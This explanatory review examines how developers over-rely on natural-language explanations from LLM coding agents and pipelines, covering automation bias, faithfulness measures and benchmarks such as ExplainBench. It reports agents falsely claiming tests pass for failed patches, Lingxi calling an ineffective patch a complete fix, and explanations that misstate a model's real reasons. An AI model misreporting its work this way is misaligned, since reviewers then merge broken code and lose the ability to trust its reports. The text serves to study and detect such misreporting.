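# Over-trust and hidden errors when software tools explain their own work in natural language

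## Explanations written by coding tools, and what counts as relying on them too much

Many programmers now use tools built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write code, tests and requirements (statements of what a program must do). These tools also explain their work. An explanation here means natural-language text in which a tool describes what its output does, why the output is right (the rationale), or how the tool made it. A good explanation can save a developer an hour of reading code, but developers may also accept wrong work because the explanation sounded right. If the tool worked in many steps, the explanation may also not show which step introduced the mistake.

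### Where explanations appear

| Explanation | Usual reader | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment inside a source file | Whoever changes the code next | Whether a line is safe to alter or reuse |
| Chat answer | The developer who asked | Whether to copy the code into the project |
| Description of a test | Developer or tester | Whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters |
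| Note justifying a requirement | Product manager, analyst or client | Whether to build the feature, and in what form |
| Pull request description | Reviewer | Whether to approve the change or send it back |
| Closing report at the end of a task | The developer who set the task | Whether to accept the work or ask for another round |
| Reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer | A developer, now and then | Whether to stop the run, or where to look for a mistake |

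*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which some programmers checked a model's code only by asking the model to explain it. The explanation may be wrong even when the model has just written the code.

A pull request is a proposed code change that goes to a reviewer before it joins the main codebase. When a tool opens one, the reviewer mostly gets the diff (the list of lines added and removed) and a description that the tool wrote itself. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven things that reviewers want to know about a change, and picks out five that such a description is least able to settle, because the tool is reporting on its own work. These are whether the change is necessary, whether to split it up, what checks support it, whether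 the description matches the code, and which model and prompt produced the change.

Readers pay much less attention to the last two rows of the table. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Most never went out of their way to look at the reasoning trace. One said of comparing the work with the agent's running reasons and closing summary, "I can easily eyeball it". These developers mostly handed over small tasks, which made a glance seem sufficient.

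### Coding agents and pipelines

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports a task done. Given a bug report, it might find the relevant function, change a line, run the tests, make another change after a failure, and finish by writing a paragraph about what it fixed. A tool that only completes the line a programmer is typing is not an agent. The full record of one run, with the agent's messages, actions and results, is its trajectory. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have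 changed what they assign to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to ability alone. The levels matter more here than the trend, because an agent that can do half a day's work alone produces far more than a person can check in a few minutes, and it still does not succeed unaided on many such tasks.

A pipeline is a chain of model calls or agents in which each step works on the output of earlier ones. The handoff is the text or files that one step passes to the next. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed writes a specification, has an agent research the problem, questions that agent further, and then runs a last agent that writes a summary and the prompt that launches the coding agent. Another developer settles, in order, a product requirements document, a technical specification, the user interface, an implementation plan, and a list of tasks that the model can "blindly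 follow". A chain can also form without anyone designing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes subagents that other agents started in its count of the agents that the company's researchers run at once.

Reviewers turn from the code to the explanation mainly because the changes are so long. Agents make changes that span tens to hundreds of lines, and *ExplainBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' explanations, starts from the observation that manual review of such changes is becoming infeasible. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly commits (saved changes to the code) had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Even at the lower figure, a reviewer with a forty-hour week and no other duties would have to read 250 lines an hour. Each repair adds to the load, since the agent may have changed other code while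 fixing the problem the reviewer reported. The tools also make it easy to accept changes. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes interfaces in which a user can accept them file by file, or all at once with an "Accept All" button. One of the interviewed developers, who works on a component of a larger system, still reads and approves every line, because colleagues make integration decisions that depend on someone knowing exactly how the code works. Others let the agent run freely when they only want a prototype.

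### Plausible, correct and faithful

Suppose that an online shop ships orders of 50 euros or more free of charge. Its code contains the condition `total > 50`, so a customer who spends exactly 50 euros has to pay for shipping, and complains. A developer passes the complaint to a coding agent. The agent changes the condition to `total > 49` and writes:

> The old check left out orders of exactly 50 euros. These now ship free, and smaller orders still pay for shipping.

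An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. Most readers would find this one convincing because it identifies the real bug and sounds sure. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study, reviewers complained that an agent writes like a person who is very sure of their solution. An explanation is correct if its statements about the code are true. The last statement here is false, because an order of 49.50 euros now ships free as well. Someone who looks at the single changed line has a fair chance of noticing this, but the chance is much smaller if the line is among four hundred others.

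The explanation and the code can also go wrong independently. If the agent had written `total >= 50` and explained that orders "over 50 euros" now ship free, the fix would be right and the explanation wrong. This small difference matters because many bugs occur at boundaries. *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) applied this strict standard to 20 explanations by Codex, an early code model, marking "less than or equal to x" as an error where the code checked "less than x".

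An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the model to give its output. Suppose an agent makes the right fix, `total >= 50`, and explains, "I included 50 because the shipping policy sets the limit at 50 euros or more." The policy does set that limit and the code now follows it, so the explanation is plausible and correct. But if the agent took the limit from an old test that expected free shipping at 50, and the policy file had no influence on it, the explanation is unfaithful. If the shop later raises the limit in its policy and nobody updates the test, a developer who believes that the agent works from the policy will wrongly expect it to pick up the change.

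The reverse also happens. With the bad fix, `total > 49`, the agent might write, "I assumed that totals are whole euros, so no order under 50 ships free." If that assumption did drive the edit, the explanation gives the real cause, but its claim about the code is false because an order of 49.50 would ship free. This explanation is arguably the more useful of the two for a reviewer, since it states the mistaken assumption.

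In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) defines faithfulness as a measurable difference between the set of concepts that an explanation implies were influential and the set that actually were. In the unfaithful example, the first set contains the policy and the second contains the test. To estimate the second set, Matton has another language model alter concepts in the input, then estimates statistically how much each one affects the answer. For the shop, that would mean changing the limit in the policy file, rerunning the agent to see whether the fix changes, and then doing the same with the test.

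These methods are indirect because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. Correctness is easier to check, since a developer can run the code with an order of 49.50 and look at the result. It is usually what matters most to someone deciding whether to merge a change. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know where a mistake came from or what the tool will do next time. Plausibility alone helps neither of them, yet *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds that most evaluations of models' explanations of their own answers focus on it.

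### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the tool's output. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) draws this distinction and treats trust as one influence on reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear. A developer who reports distrusting a tool may still press "Accept All" before a deadline. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees, speaking of libraries they had never used, said "I usually will have to trust the model", which describes a lack of alternatives as much as an attitude. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence about what a developer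 will do with a wrong output.

An output is right or wrong, and the developer accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and over-trust is the attitude that leads to it. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that covers the two desirable outcomes: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

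Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a developer accepts 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | 72 | 8 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Suggestion is wrong | 10 (over-reliance) | 10 | 20 |

The denominator for each reliance rate is its row total. The over-reliance rate is 10/20, or 50%, because the developer accepted half of the errors. The under-reliance rate is 8/80, or 10%. Overall accuracy is 82%, because 72 acceptances and 10 rejections out of 100 decisions were correct.

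Developers can reach that 82% by making very different mistakes. A second developer who rejects all 20 wrong suggestions but also rejects 18 of the 80 right ones makes the same number of good decisions (62 + 20). This developer has an over-reliance rate of zero and an under-reliance rate of 22.5%, and wastes good work rather than shipping bugs as the first developer does. A third, who accepts everything without looking, scores 80%, only two points behind the others, with an over-reliance rate of 100%.

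The reason is in the weights. If $p$ is the share of suggestions that are right, $u$ the under-reliance rate and $o$ the over-reliance rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o).$$

Over-reliance has a weight of $1-p$ in the accuracy score, so it matters less to the score as tools improve. When 95% of suggestions are right, catching none of the errors instead of all of them lowers accuracy by only five points. The first developer, with the same two rates as before, would score 88%, while the one who never looks would score 95%. Measuring accuracy alone can therefore favor not checking, even when the few remaining errors have serious consequences. Estes and colleagues make a similar point about code review, and the primary measure in their planned experiments with human reviewers is how often people approve incorrect changes.

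The choice of denominator also causes confusion. The first developer accepted 82 suggestions, of which 10, or about 12%, were wrong. A team counting defects in its accepted code would find that 12%, while a researcher studying over-reliance would report 50%, the share of wrong suggestions that the developer accepted. Calculating either reliance rate also requires knowing which suggestions were right. An experimenter who planted the errors knows this, but a working team often finds out only when something breaks, and may never find out about the suggestions it rejected.

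### How the two risks connect

One risk is over-reliance, where a developer accepts wrong work because the explanation of it is plausible. The other concerns pipelines, where the finished work may not show which step introduced an error. Fan and Tian (2026) observe in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* that a diff shows little about how the code came about. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes coding agents whose output comes without its causal history, so developers cannot trace what led to a suspect piece of code. The agent's trajectory contains much of that history, but in raw form it is often too long to use during a review.

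Both risks arise in the explanation, because it is often the only part a person reads and may also be the input to the next step. Suppose the shop builds its free-shipping rule with a pipeline of agents. The first agent summarises the policy as "orders over 50 euros ship free". The coding agent receives the summary and writes `total > 50`. A third agent uses the same summary to write tests for orders of 40 and 60 euros, and both pass. The pull request description reads: "Adds free shipping for orders over 50 euros. All tests pass."

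Every statement in that description is true of the code, and the tests pass, so a reviewer who checked both would find nothing wrong. The error arose in the first handoff, where "50 or more" became "over 50", and each later step treated that wording as the requirement. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with single agents, whose patches can look plausible while omitting required behaviour, and whose long traces and confident summaries often hide the omission. To catch the shop's error, the reviewer would have to check the policy itself, which does not appear in the diff, the tests or the description.

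## Why a fluent explanation can persuade without informing

### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept bad advice from machines, well before language models wrote code. It leads people to miss problems the machine failed to flag (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions without checking them or despite other evidence (commission errors). *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) applies this distinction to code review. Accepting a duplicated routine would be a commission error, and overlooking a missing test would be an omission error.

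*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an early experiment in which eighty students operated a simplified flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

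The aid gave no alert in 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. The aid still raised the total number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100, so anyone looking only at the total would have missed the new errors.

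The students underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. They still followed it over instruments they knew to be right, so excessive trust can't be the whole cause. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for this reason. They think it misdescribes the causes and steers organisations towards training, which addresses only some of them. Divided attention is another likely cause. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, concludes that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Skitka's students had to track a target the whole time, and code reviewers usually have their own code to write.

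In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious remedies. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction, showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and adding a second crew member each made no measurable difference. Teaching participants about the two types of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. This is discouraging for code review because an explanation that doesn't mention a missing case invites an omission error.

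### Fluency and the feeling of understanding

The flight aid gave bare instructions, whereas a coding tool also gives reasons in good prose. People judge truth partly by processing fluency, the ease with which they take something in. *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports that 229 students judged statements of the form "City A is in Country B" true more often when the text was in a colour that stood out from the background. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect, which can persist even when people are warned that the statements are false. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which participants heard statements from a speaker whom the experimenters had labelled as a source of falsehoods. Later, they were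 still more likely to judge those statements true than statements they had never heard.

Reber and Unkelbach don't regard believing fluent statements as a simple mistake. If most statements a person meets are true, believing the familiar ones will usually be right. People can also adjust. When one experimenter trained participants on statements where the easily read ones were false, they began to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. But the argument depends on the share of statements that are true. If true and false statements are equally fluent, a fluent statement is no more likely to be true than any other.

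Making an explanation harder to read may not make reviewers think harder. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) found that a degraded font improved people's performance on logic problems, and suggested that difficulty acts as an alarm that triggers analytic thinking. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, a reply to a later defence of that work, disputes this account. It argues that the ease of reading a problem and the ease with which an answer comes to mind are distinct and affect reasoning differently. When a tool gives a finished answer with a reason attached, the answer comes to mind easily, whatever the font.

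Explanations may also give readers a false sense that they understand the code. The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. In the original study, students explained devices such as a sewing machine, a can opener and a photocopier. According to Spinellis, people overestimate their knowledge of how things work more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical article, draws on these experiments to argue that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, possibly in science too.

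Spinellis argues that programmers used to discover that they didn't understand code when they couldn't make a change to it. A reviewer gets no such signal from a generated change that has already passed its automated tests. Spinellis is applying the psychology here and has no experiment on reviewers to support the argument. Reviewers can still create the signal themselves by predicting what the code will do and checking the prediction. For example, after reading that orders of exactly 50 euros "now ship free, and smaller orders still pay", a reviewer could predict from the code itself what happens to an order of 49.50 euros, then run it.

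### What a convincing explanation is worth as evidence

An explanation is evidence that an output is right only if wrong outputs get convincing explanations less often than right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of a tool's outputs are right, and that a reader finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right outputs and 85% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing}) = \frac{0.80\times 0.90}{0.80\times 0.90 + 0.20\times 0.85} = \frac{0.72}{0.89} \approx 0.81.$$

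Suppose a reader should be 80% sure that a tool's output is correct before reading its explanation, and 81% sure afterwards. If the reader ends up 95% sure, the explanation has persuaded without informing.

If only 30% of the wrong outputs get a convincing explanation and everything else stays the same, the reader should be 92% sure that an output with a convincing explanation is right. The two cases compare as follows per 100 outputs.

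| | 85% of wrong outputs explained convincingly | 30% of wrong outputs explained convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong, convincing | 17 | 6 |
| Right, unconvincing | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 3 | 14 |
| Chance of being right if convincing | 72/89 = 81% | 72/78 = 92% |
| Chance of being right if unconvincing | 8/11 = 73% | 8/22 = 36% |

The ratio of the two rates determines how much the odds change. Dividing 90% by 85% gives about 1.06, which barely changes the initial odds of four to one. Dividing 90% by 30% gives 3, which raises them to twelve to one. Making all explanations more convincing doesn't help, because if both rates were 99%, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at four to one.

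If a developer accepts every output with a convincing explanation and rejects the rest, their over-reliance rate equals the share of wrong outputs that have convincing explanations, which is 85% in the first case and 30% in the second. In the first case, the developer makes 75 good decisions out of 100, five fewer than someone who accepts everything unread, because most of the few outputs they reject are correct. In the second case, the developer makes 86 good decisions.

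The ratio also depends on who is reading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees the flawed reasoning. Similarly, a developer who knows the shipping code well may reject explanations that would satisfy a newcomer. Specific claims also help, because a reader can catch a false statement about an order of 49.50 more easily than a false assurance that the change "handles edge cases".

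### When checking pays

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. People weigh, often unconsciously, the effort and time each option takes against the reward for being right. On this account, they skip the check when it takes too much effort or time for what is at stake.

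For a developer, let $e$ be the chance that an output contains a bug, $d$ the chance that a check would find it, $L$ the extra hours lost if the bug escapes, and $t$ the hours that the check takes. Checking saves time on average when

$$e \times d \times L > t.$$

After a convincing explanation from the first tool above, the chance of error is 17/89, or 19%. If an escaped bug wastes ten hours and a half-hour check finds it 60% of the time, the check saves an average of 0.19 × 0.6 × 10 hours, or about 69 minutes. With the second tool, the chance of error is 6/78, or 8%, and the same check saves about 28 minutes, slightly less than the time it takes. A developer can then reasonably skip the check, but will sometimes accept a wrong output and be counted as over-relying each time.

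Small differences in the inputs reverse the answer. If a code change is so long that a proper check takes two hours, checking the first tool's work isn't worthwhile either, unless an escaped bug would take more than about seventeen and a half hours to fix. If the explanation persuades a developer that the chance of error is 5%, when it is really 19%, the developer will expect the half-hour check to save only 18 minutes and will skip it. And if other people will do three quarters of the repair work, the check saves the reviewer only about 17 minutes, so it is worthwhile for the team but not for the reviewer.

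In five maze-solving experiments with 731 participants in all, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones, and that higher pay for right answers also reduced it. Their account predicts both results. Skitka's results fit it less well, because looking at a gauge takes almost no effort and the students still followed most of the wrong instructions. But they had to look away from the target to do it, and they took part for course credit, so they had little to lose.

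A tool can change the calculation by making $t$ smaller. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further and argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. They compare this to problems in computer science where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick. Someone may have to search a whole maze to find out whether it has a way out, but if a path is highlighted, they only need to check that it doesn't cross a wall.

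Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. In five of them, the person and the AI together clearly did better than either alone, and those were the only five in which the explanation let the person verify the answer. Three more are ambiguous, because the teams did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were published, so this match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Written rationales appear among both the successes and the failures, which suggests that prose itself is not the problem.

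An explanation of code may or may not help a reviewer check it. If a tool writes "I reviewed the boundary conditions carefully", the reviewer still has to do all the checking. A specific claim, such as "An order of 49.50 still pays for shipping, and this test shows it", takes two minutes to check. Even if that check found the bug only 30% of the time, it would save about 34 minutes with the first tool and 14 with the second. If the explanation turns out to be false, though, the code may still be correct, just as a highlighted path that runs through a wall, in Fok and Weld's example, doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

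### Whether a model's explanation reports its causes

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model's explanation of its own output shows how the model produced it. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in their view it has no access to the internal steps that produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer that the user wanted explained. And since models tend to agree with users and to make things up, they may give a coherent justification for a wrong output as readily as for a right one.

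Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit these explanations. Many of the tests, including Matton's, alter the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. But the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a new answer may be due to chance. Even removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also keep its answer after a tester deletes everything the explanation presented as decisive, because it falls back on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that this outcome can itself count as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. Their objection therefore applies more to single runs and artificial edits than to testing by intervention in general.

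Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In their test a model reads, for example, a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer together with another patient who differs in at most two features. It predicts what the first model will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

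$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, they have gained 10 points out of a possible 30, and the NSG is 33%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the predictors.

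Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped the predictors. The share of mistakes the explanations removed (the NSG) ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models, and from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes across subjects.

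An explanation might help someone predict a model simply because it is a sensible account of the case, without any insight into the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. But the borrowed explanations still scored between 28.0% and 33.2%, roughly nine-tenths as much. Most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could supply, so an explanation can help someone predict a model without reporting what caused its answer.

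Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest model in their published breakdown and in about 6% to 9% for the leading models. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation was plausible, and someone who read it alone could not have known that the principle was not guiding the model.

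The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mayne and colleagues drew their comparison cases from real records, which avoids artificial edits, and they measured the effect of chance. Answers from Qwen3-32B, one of the models they examined, vary between runs, so even a perfect predictor would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured figure was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the study but don't discuss this type of measure. We don't yet know whether the result applies to software. The test used questions with two possible answers and other models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure to free text is an unsolved problem. They also warn that an average may not be enough where safety is critical.

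### Which property a reviewer needs

An explanation can faithfully report what led the model to its output and still be wrong about the code, because the model may have relied on a false assumption, such as that all order totals are whole euros. Fok and Weld therefore call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions about a single output, though it may help with debugging a model or predicting how it will behave elsewhere. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

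Whether an explanation must accurately describe the agent's process depends on how the reviewer uses it. Suppose an agent sets a limit of 50 and writes that it took the number from the shipping policy. If the reviewer runs the boundary case and reads the policy, the agent's actual reason for choosing 50 doesn't matter. But a reviewer who approves the change because of that explanation, without opening the policy, is relying on the agent's account of its own process instead of checking the result, and an unfaithful account can let a wrong limit through.

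| Decision | What the explanation has to be | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge this change after checking it | Correct | Run an order of 49.50 |
| Merge it because the agent says it followed the policy | Faithful, and correct about the policy | Open the policy |
| Rewrite the agent's instructions after a bug | Faithful | Change the suspected cause and rerun the agent several times |
| Give the agent similar tasks with less review | Faithful across many cases | Predict from its explanations what it will do next, then compare |

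The tests in the last two rows take much longer than those in the first two, and a developer reviewing a single change will rarely have time for them. A team that runs the same agent every day can spread the effort over hundreds of tasks.

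## Benchmark tests of whether explanations of code are true

A developer can check one explanation by running the code it describes. Benchmarks repeat that check over hundreds of explanations to estimate how often a tool's explanations are true. Explanations are harder to score than code because they can't be run against tests, and two correct explanations of the same bug may share almost no words.

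*Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) describes an early benchmark, HumanEvalExplain, in which a model explains a correct function and then tries to recreate it from that explanation alone. The score depends on how many of the recreated functions pass their tests. Because the benchmark only uses correct functions, it can't show how a model explains incorrect code, where a false explanation does the most harm.

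### How ExplainBench works

Pan, Kang, Yusuf and Roychoudhury built *ExplainBench* to test how coding agents explain their bug fixes. An agent tries to fix a real bug and explains its patch (the change it made to the code). A second model, the reader, then answers multiple-choice questions from the explanation. The researchers get the right answers by running the code, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds convincing. For each question, the reader can also answer that the explanation doesn't contain enough information, which lets the researchers tell vague explanations from misleading ones.

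Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), a detailed Chinese news account of the study, describes four types of question, covering intended or actual behaviour in the whole program or a single function. In the earlier example of the shop's bug, the agent changed `total > 50` to `total > 49` and wrote that orders of exactly 50 euros "now ship free, and smaller orders still pay for shipping". The questions about this change might look like this, with the right answers in brackets.

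| | Intended behaviour | Behaviour after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | What rule should this test check for every order? (Shipping is free from 50 euros) | Does the test pass with the patch in place? (No, it fails at 49.50) |
| Single function | What should the condition return for an order of 50 euros? (True) | What does it return for an order of 49.50? (True) |

A reader who believed the agent's explanation would get the two questions about intended behaviour right and the other two wrong. The explanation would score 0.5 because it describes the goal correctly but misdescribes the patch.

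The whole-program questions use property-based tests, which check a general rule on many inputs. To test intended behaviour, the researchers hide the rule and the reader picks it from a list. To test actual behaviour, they show the complete test and the reader predicts its result before and after the patch. For the single-function questions, they recorded the program's variables step by step and found where the buggy and fixed versions began to differ. The reader then chooses the value an expression should have at that point, or the value the agent's patch gives it. One possible answer is that the patch has no effect.

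The benchmark covers 297 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of how many bugs an agent can fix. The researchers excluded the others for technical reasons. In 67 cases, for example, recording the program's steps changed how it ran. They found no sign that the exclusions biased the results. They chose GPT-5-mini as the reader because a stronger model might work out the answers without the explanation. As a check, two people answered 40 of the questions, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the people and the model was 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

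### Fixing bugs and explaining the fix

The agents that ranked first for fixing bugs and for explanations each ranked fourth on the other measure.

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| trae-agent | 82% | 0.558 |
| Lingxi and refact | Between 73% and 82% | Between 0.558 and 0.597 |
| OpenHands | 73% | 0.597 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 59% | 0.435 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the agents' design. According to ITBear's *AI代码助手“说一套做一套”？* (2026), a shorter news account, OpenHands must submit a structured explanation to finish a task, whereas the command that ends a trae-agent run has no field for one. The designers of mini-SWE-agent neither required an explanation nor mentioned one in its instructions. The ranking therefore partly measures whether anyone asked the agent to explain itself. Four of the five scores are also within 0.04 of each other, so the order at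 the top depends on small differences. Only mini-SWE-agent scored far below the rest, and it was also the worst at fixing bugs.

Almost all the agents explained the whole program better than the function they had changed. OpenHands scored 0.723 for explaining the intended behaviour of the whole program but only 0.353 for that of a single function. This is a problem for reviewers, because a mistake like the one at 49.50 is visible only at the level of the function.

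Explanations of the goal were more often vague than false. For questions about the intended behaviour of the whole program, trae-agent's explanations omitted necessary information in 32% of cases and misled the reader in about 5%. Claims of success were much less reliable. ITBear reports that when a patch had failed to fix the bug, the agent claimed that the tests passed in 79.3% of cases, although the same article later puts the share of false claims of success at 73%.

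With either figure, such a claim is weak evidence. Suppose that all of trae-agent's successful patches come with a claim that the tests pass, and that its failed patches do so at the 79.3% rate. A reviewer who knows that the agent fixes 82% of bugs should then be only 85% sure after reading the claim:

$$\frac{0.82}{0.82 + 0.18 \times 0.793} \approx 0.85.$$

With the lower figure, the answer is 86%. If some successful patches come without the claim, it's worth even less.

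One of Lingxi's patches shows how a report of passing tests can mislead even if it is true. The agent changed a method that the test reproducing the bug never ran, so the patch could not affect that test's result. According to Sina, Lingxi still reported 59 passing tests and described the problem as completely solved. All 59 passes may have been real, since tests that passed before an irrelevant change will usually pass after it. Asking which test failed before the change and passes now would have exposed the problem faster than reading the patch.

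The researchers also built an audit agent, which runs additional tests on a patch and uses the results to correct the explanation. It improved the explanations of all five agents. ITBear reports that mini-SWE-agent's score on the intended behaviour of the whole program rose by 56.1%, and that trae-agent's score on the actual behaviour of single functions rose by 12%. An audit cost about five US cents on average. Of the main edits, 46% added a comparison of behaviour before and after the patch, 26% added details of what the patch left unchanged, and 5% added descriptions of edge cases.

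These gains are large for the resources used, but the extra tests may not account for all of them. The agent that gained more had no instructions to explain anything, so a second attempt at writing might have helped it even without the extra tests. The audit also doesn't change the code, so a broken patch stays broken, but the reviewer is more likely to find out before merging it.

### Explanations from older repair systems

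In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,756 explanations from three program repair systems, ThinkRepair, ReInFix and MORepair. They labelled the explanations by hand and judged 69.3% incorrect. The rate ranged from 57.1% to 87.5% across the systems, and the labellers' agreement score was 0.78. The systems ran on CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o, which came out in 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current tools are wrong.

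In one example, a Java function returned text without first checking that it existed. ReInFix explained this correctly and added the check. ThinkRepair falsely claimed that the function shouldn't return that text at all. Its patch was also wrong but passed every available test. A reviewer who relied on the tests would have merged it, though someone who knew the function might have noticed the mistake in the explanation.

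Nguyen Tung and colleagues' detection method, MetaReJ, looks for such mistakes by questioning the model about altered versions of the program:

1. MetaReJ rewrites the buggy program in many ways. Some rewrites keep the bug, for example by turning a condition into nested if–else blocks. Others change what the program does, for example by replacing `>= 0` with `> 0`. Test runs confirm the difference, because a version with the same bug should fail the same tests as the original, and a version with a different bug should fail different ones.
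2. The model sees each new version together with the original patch and explains how to fix it.
3. The same model then says whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. It should answer yes if the two programs have the same bug, and no otherwise.
4. MetaReJ counts the answers that break this rule. If there are too many, it flags the original explanation as incorrect.

In the Java example, ThinkRepair gave the wrong answer for both kinds of rewrite, and ReInFix gave the right answer for both. The method doesn't need a second model as judge, but Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge that a model will pass if its answers are consistently based on the same mistaken idea.

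On average, 92% of MetaReJ's flags were justified (its precision), and it caught 64% of the incorrect explanations (its recall). At those rates, in a batch of 100 explanations of which 69 are incorrect, MetaReJ would flag about 48, and 44 of those flags would be justified. A flag is therefore a good reason to distrust an explanation. But about 25 of the 52 unflagged explanations would also be incorrect, so the absence of a flag is very little evidence that an explanation is correct.

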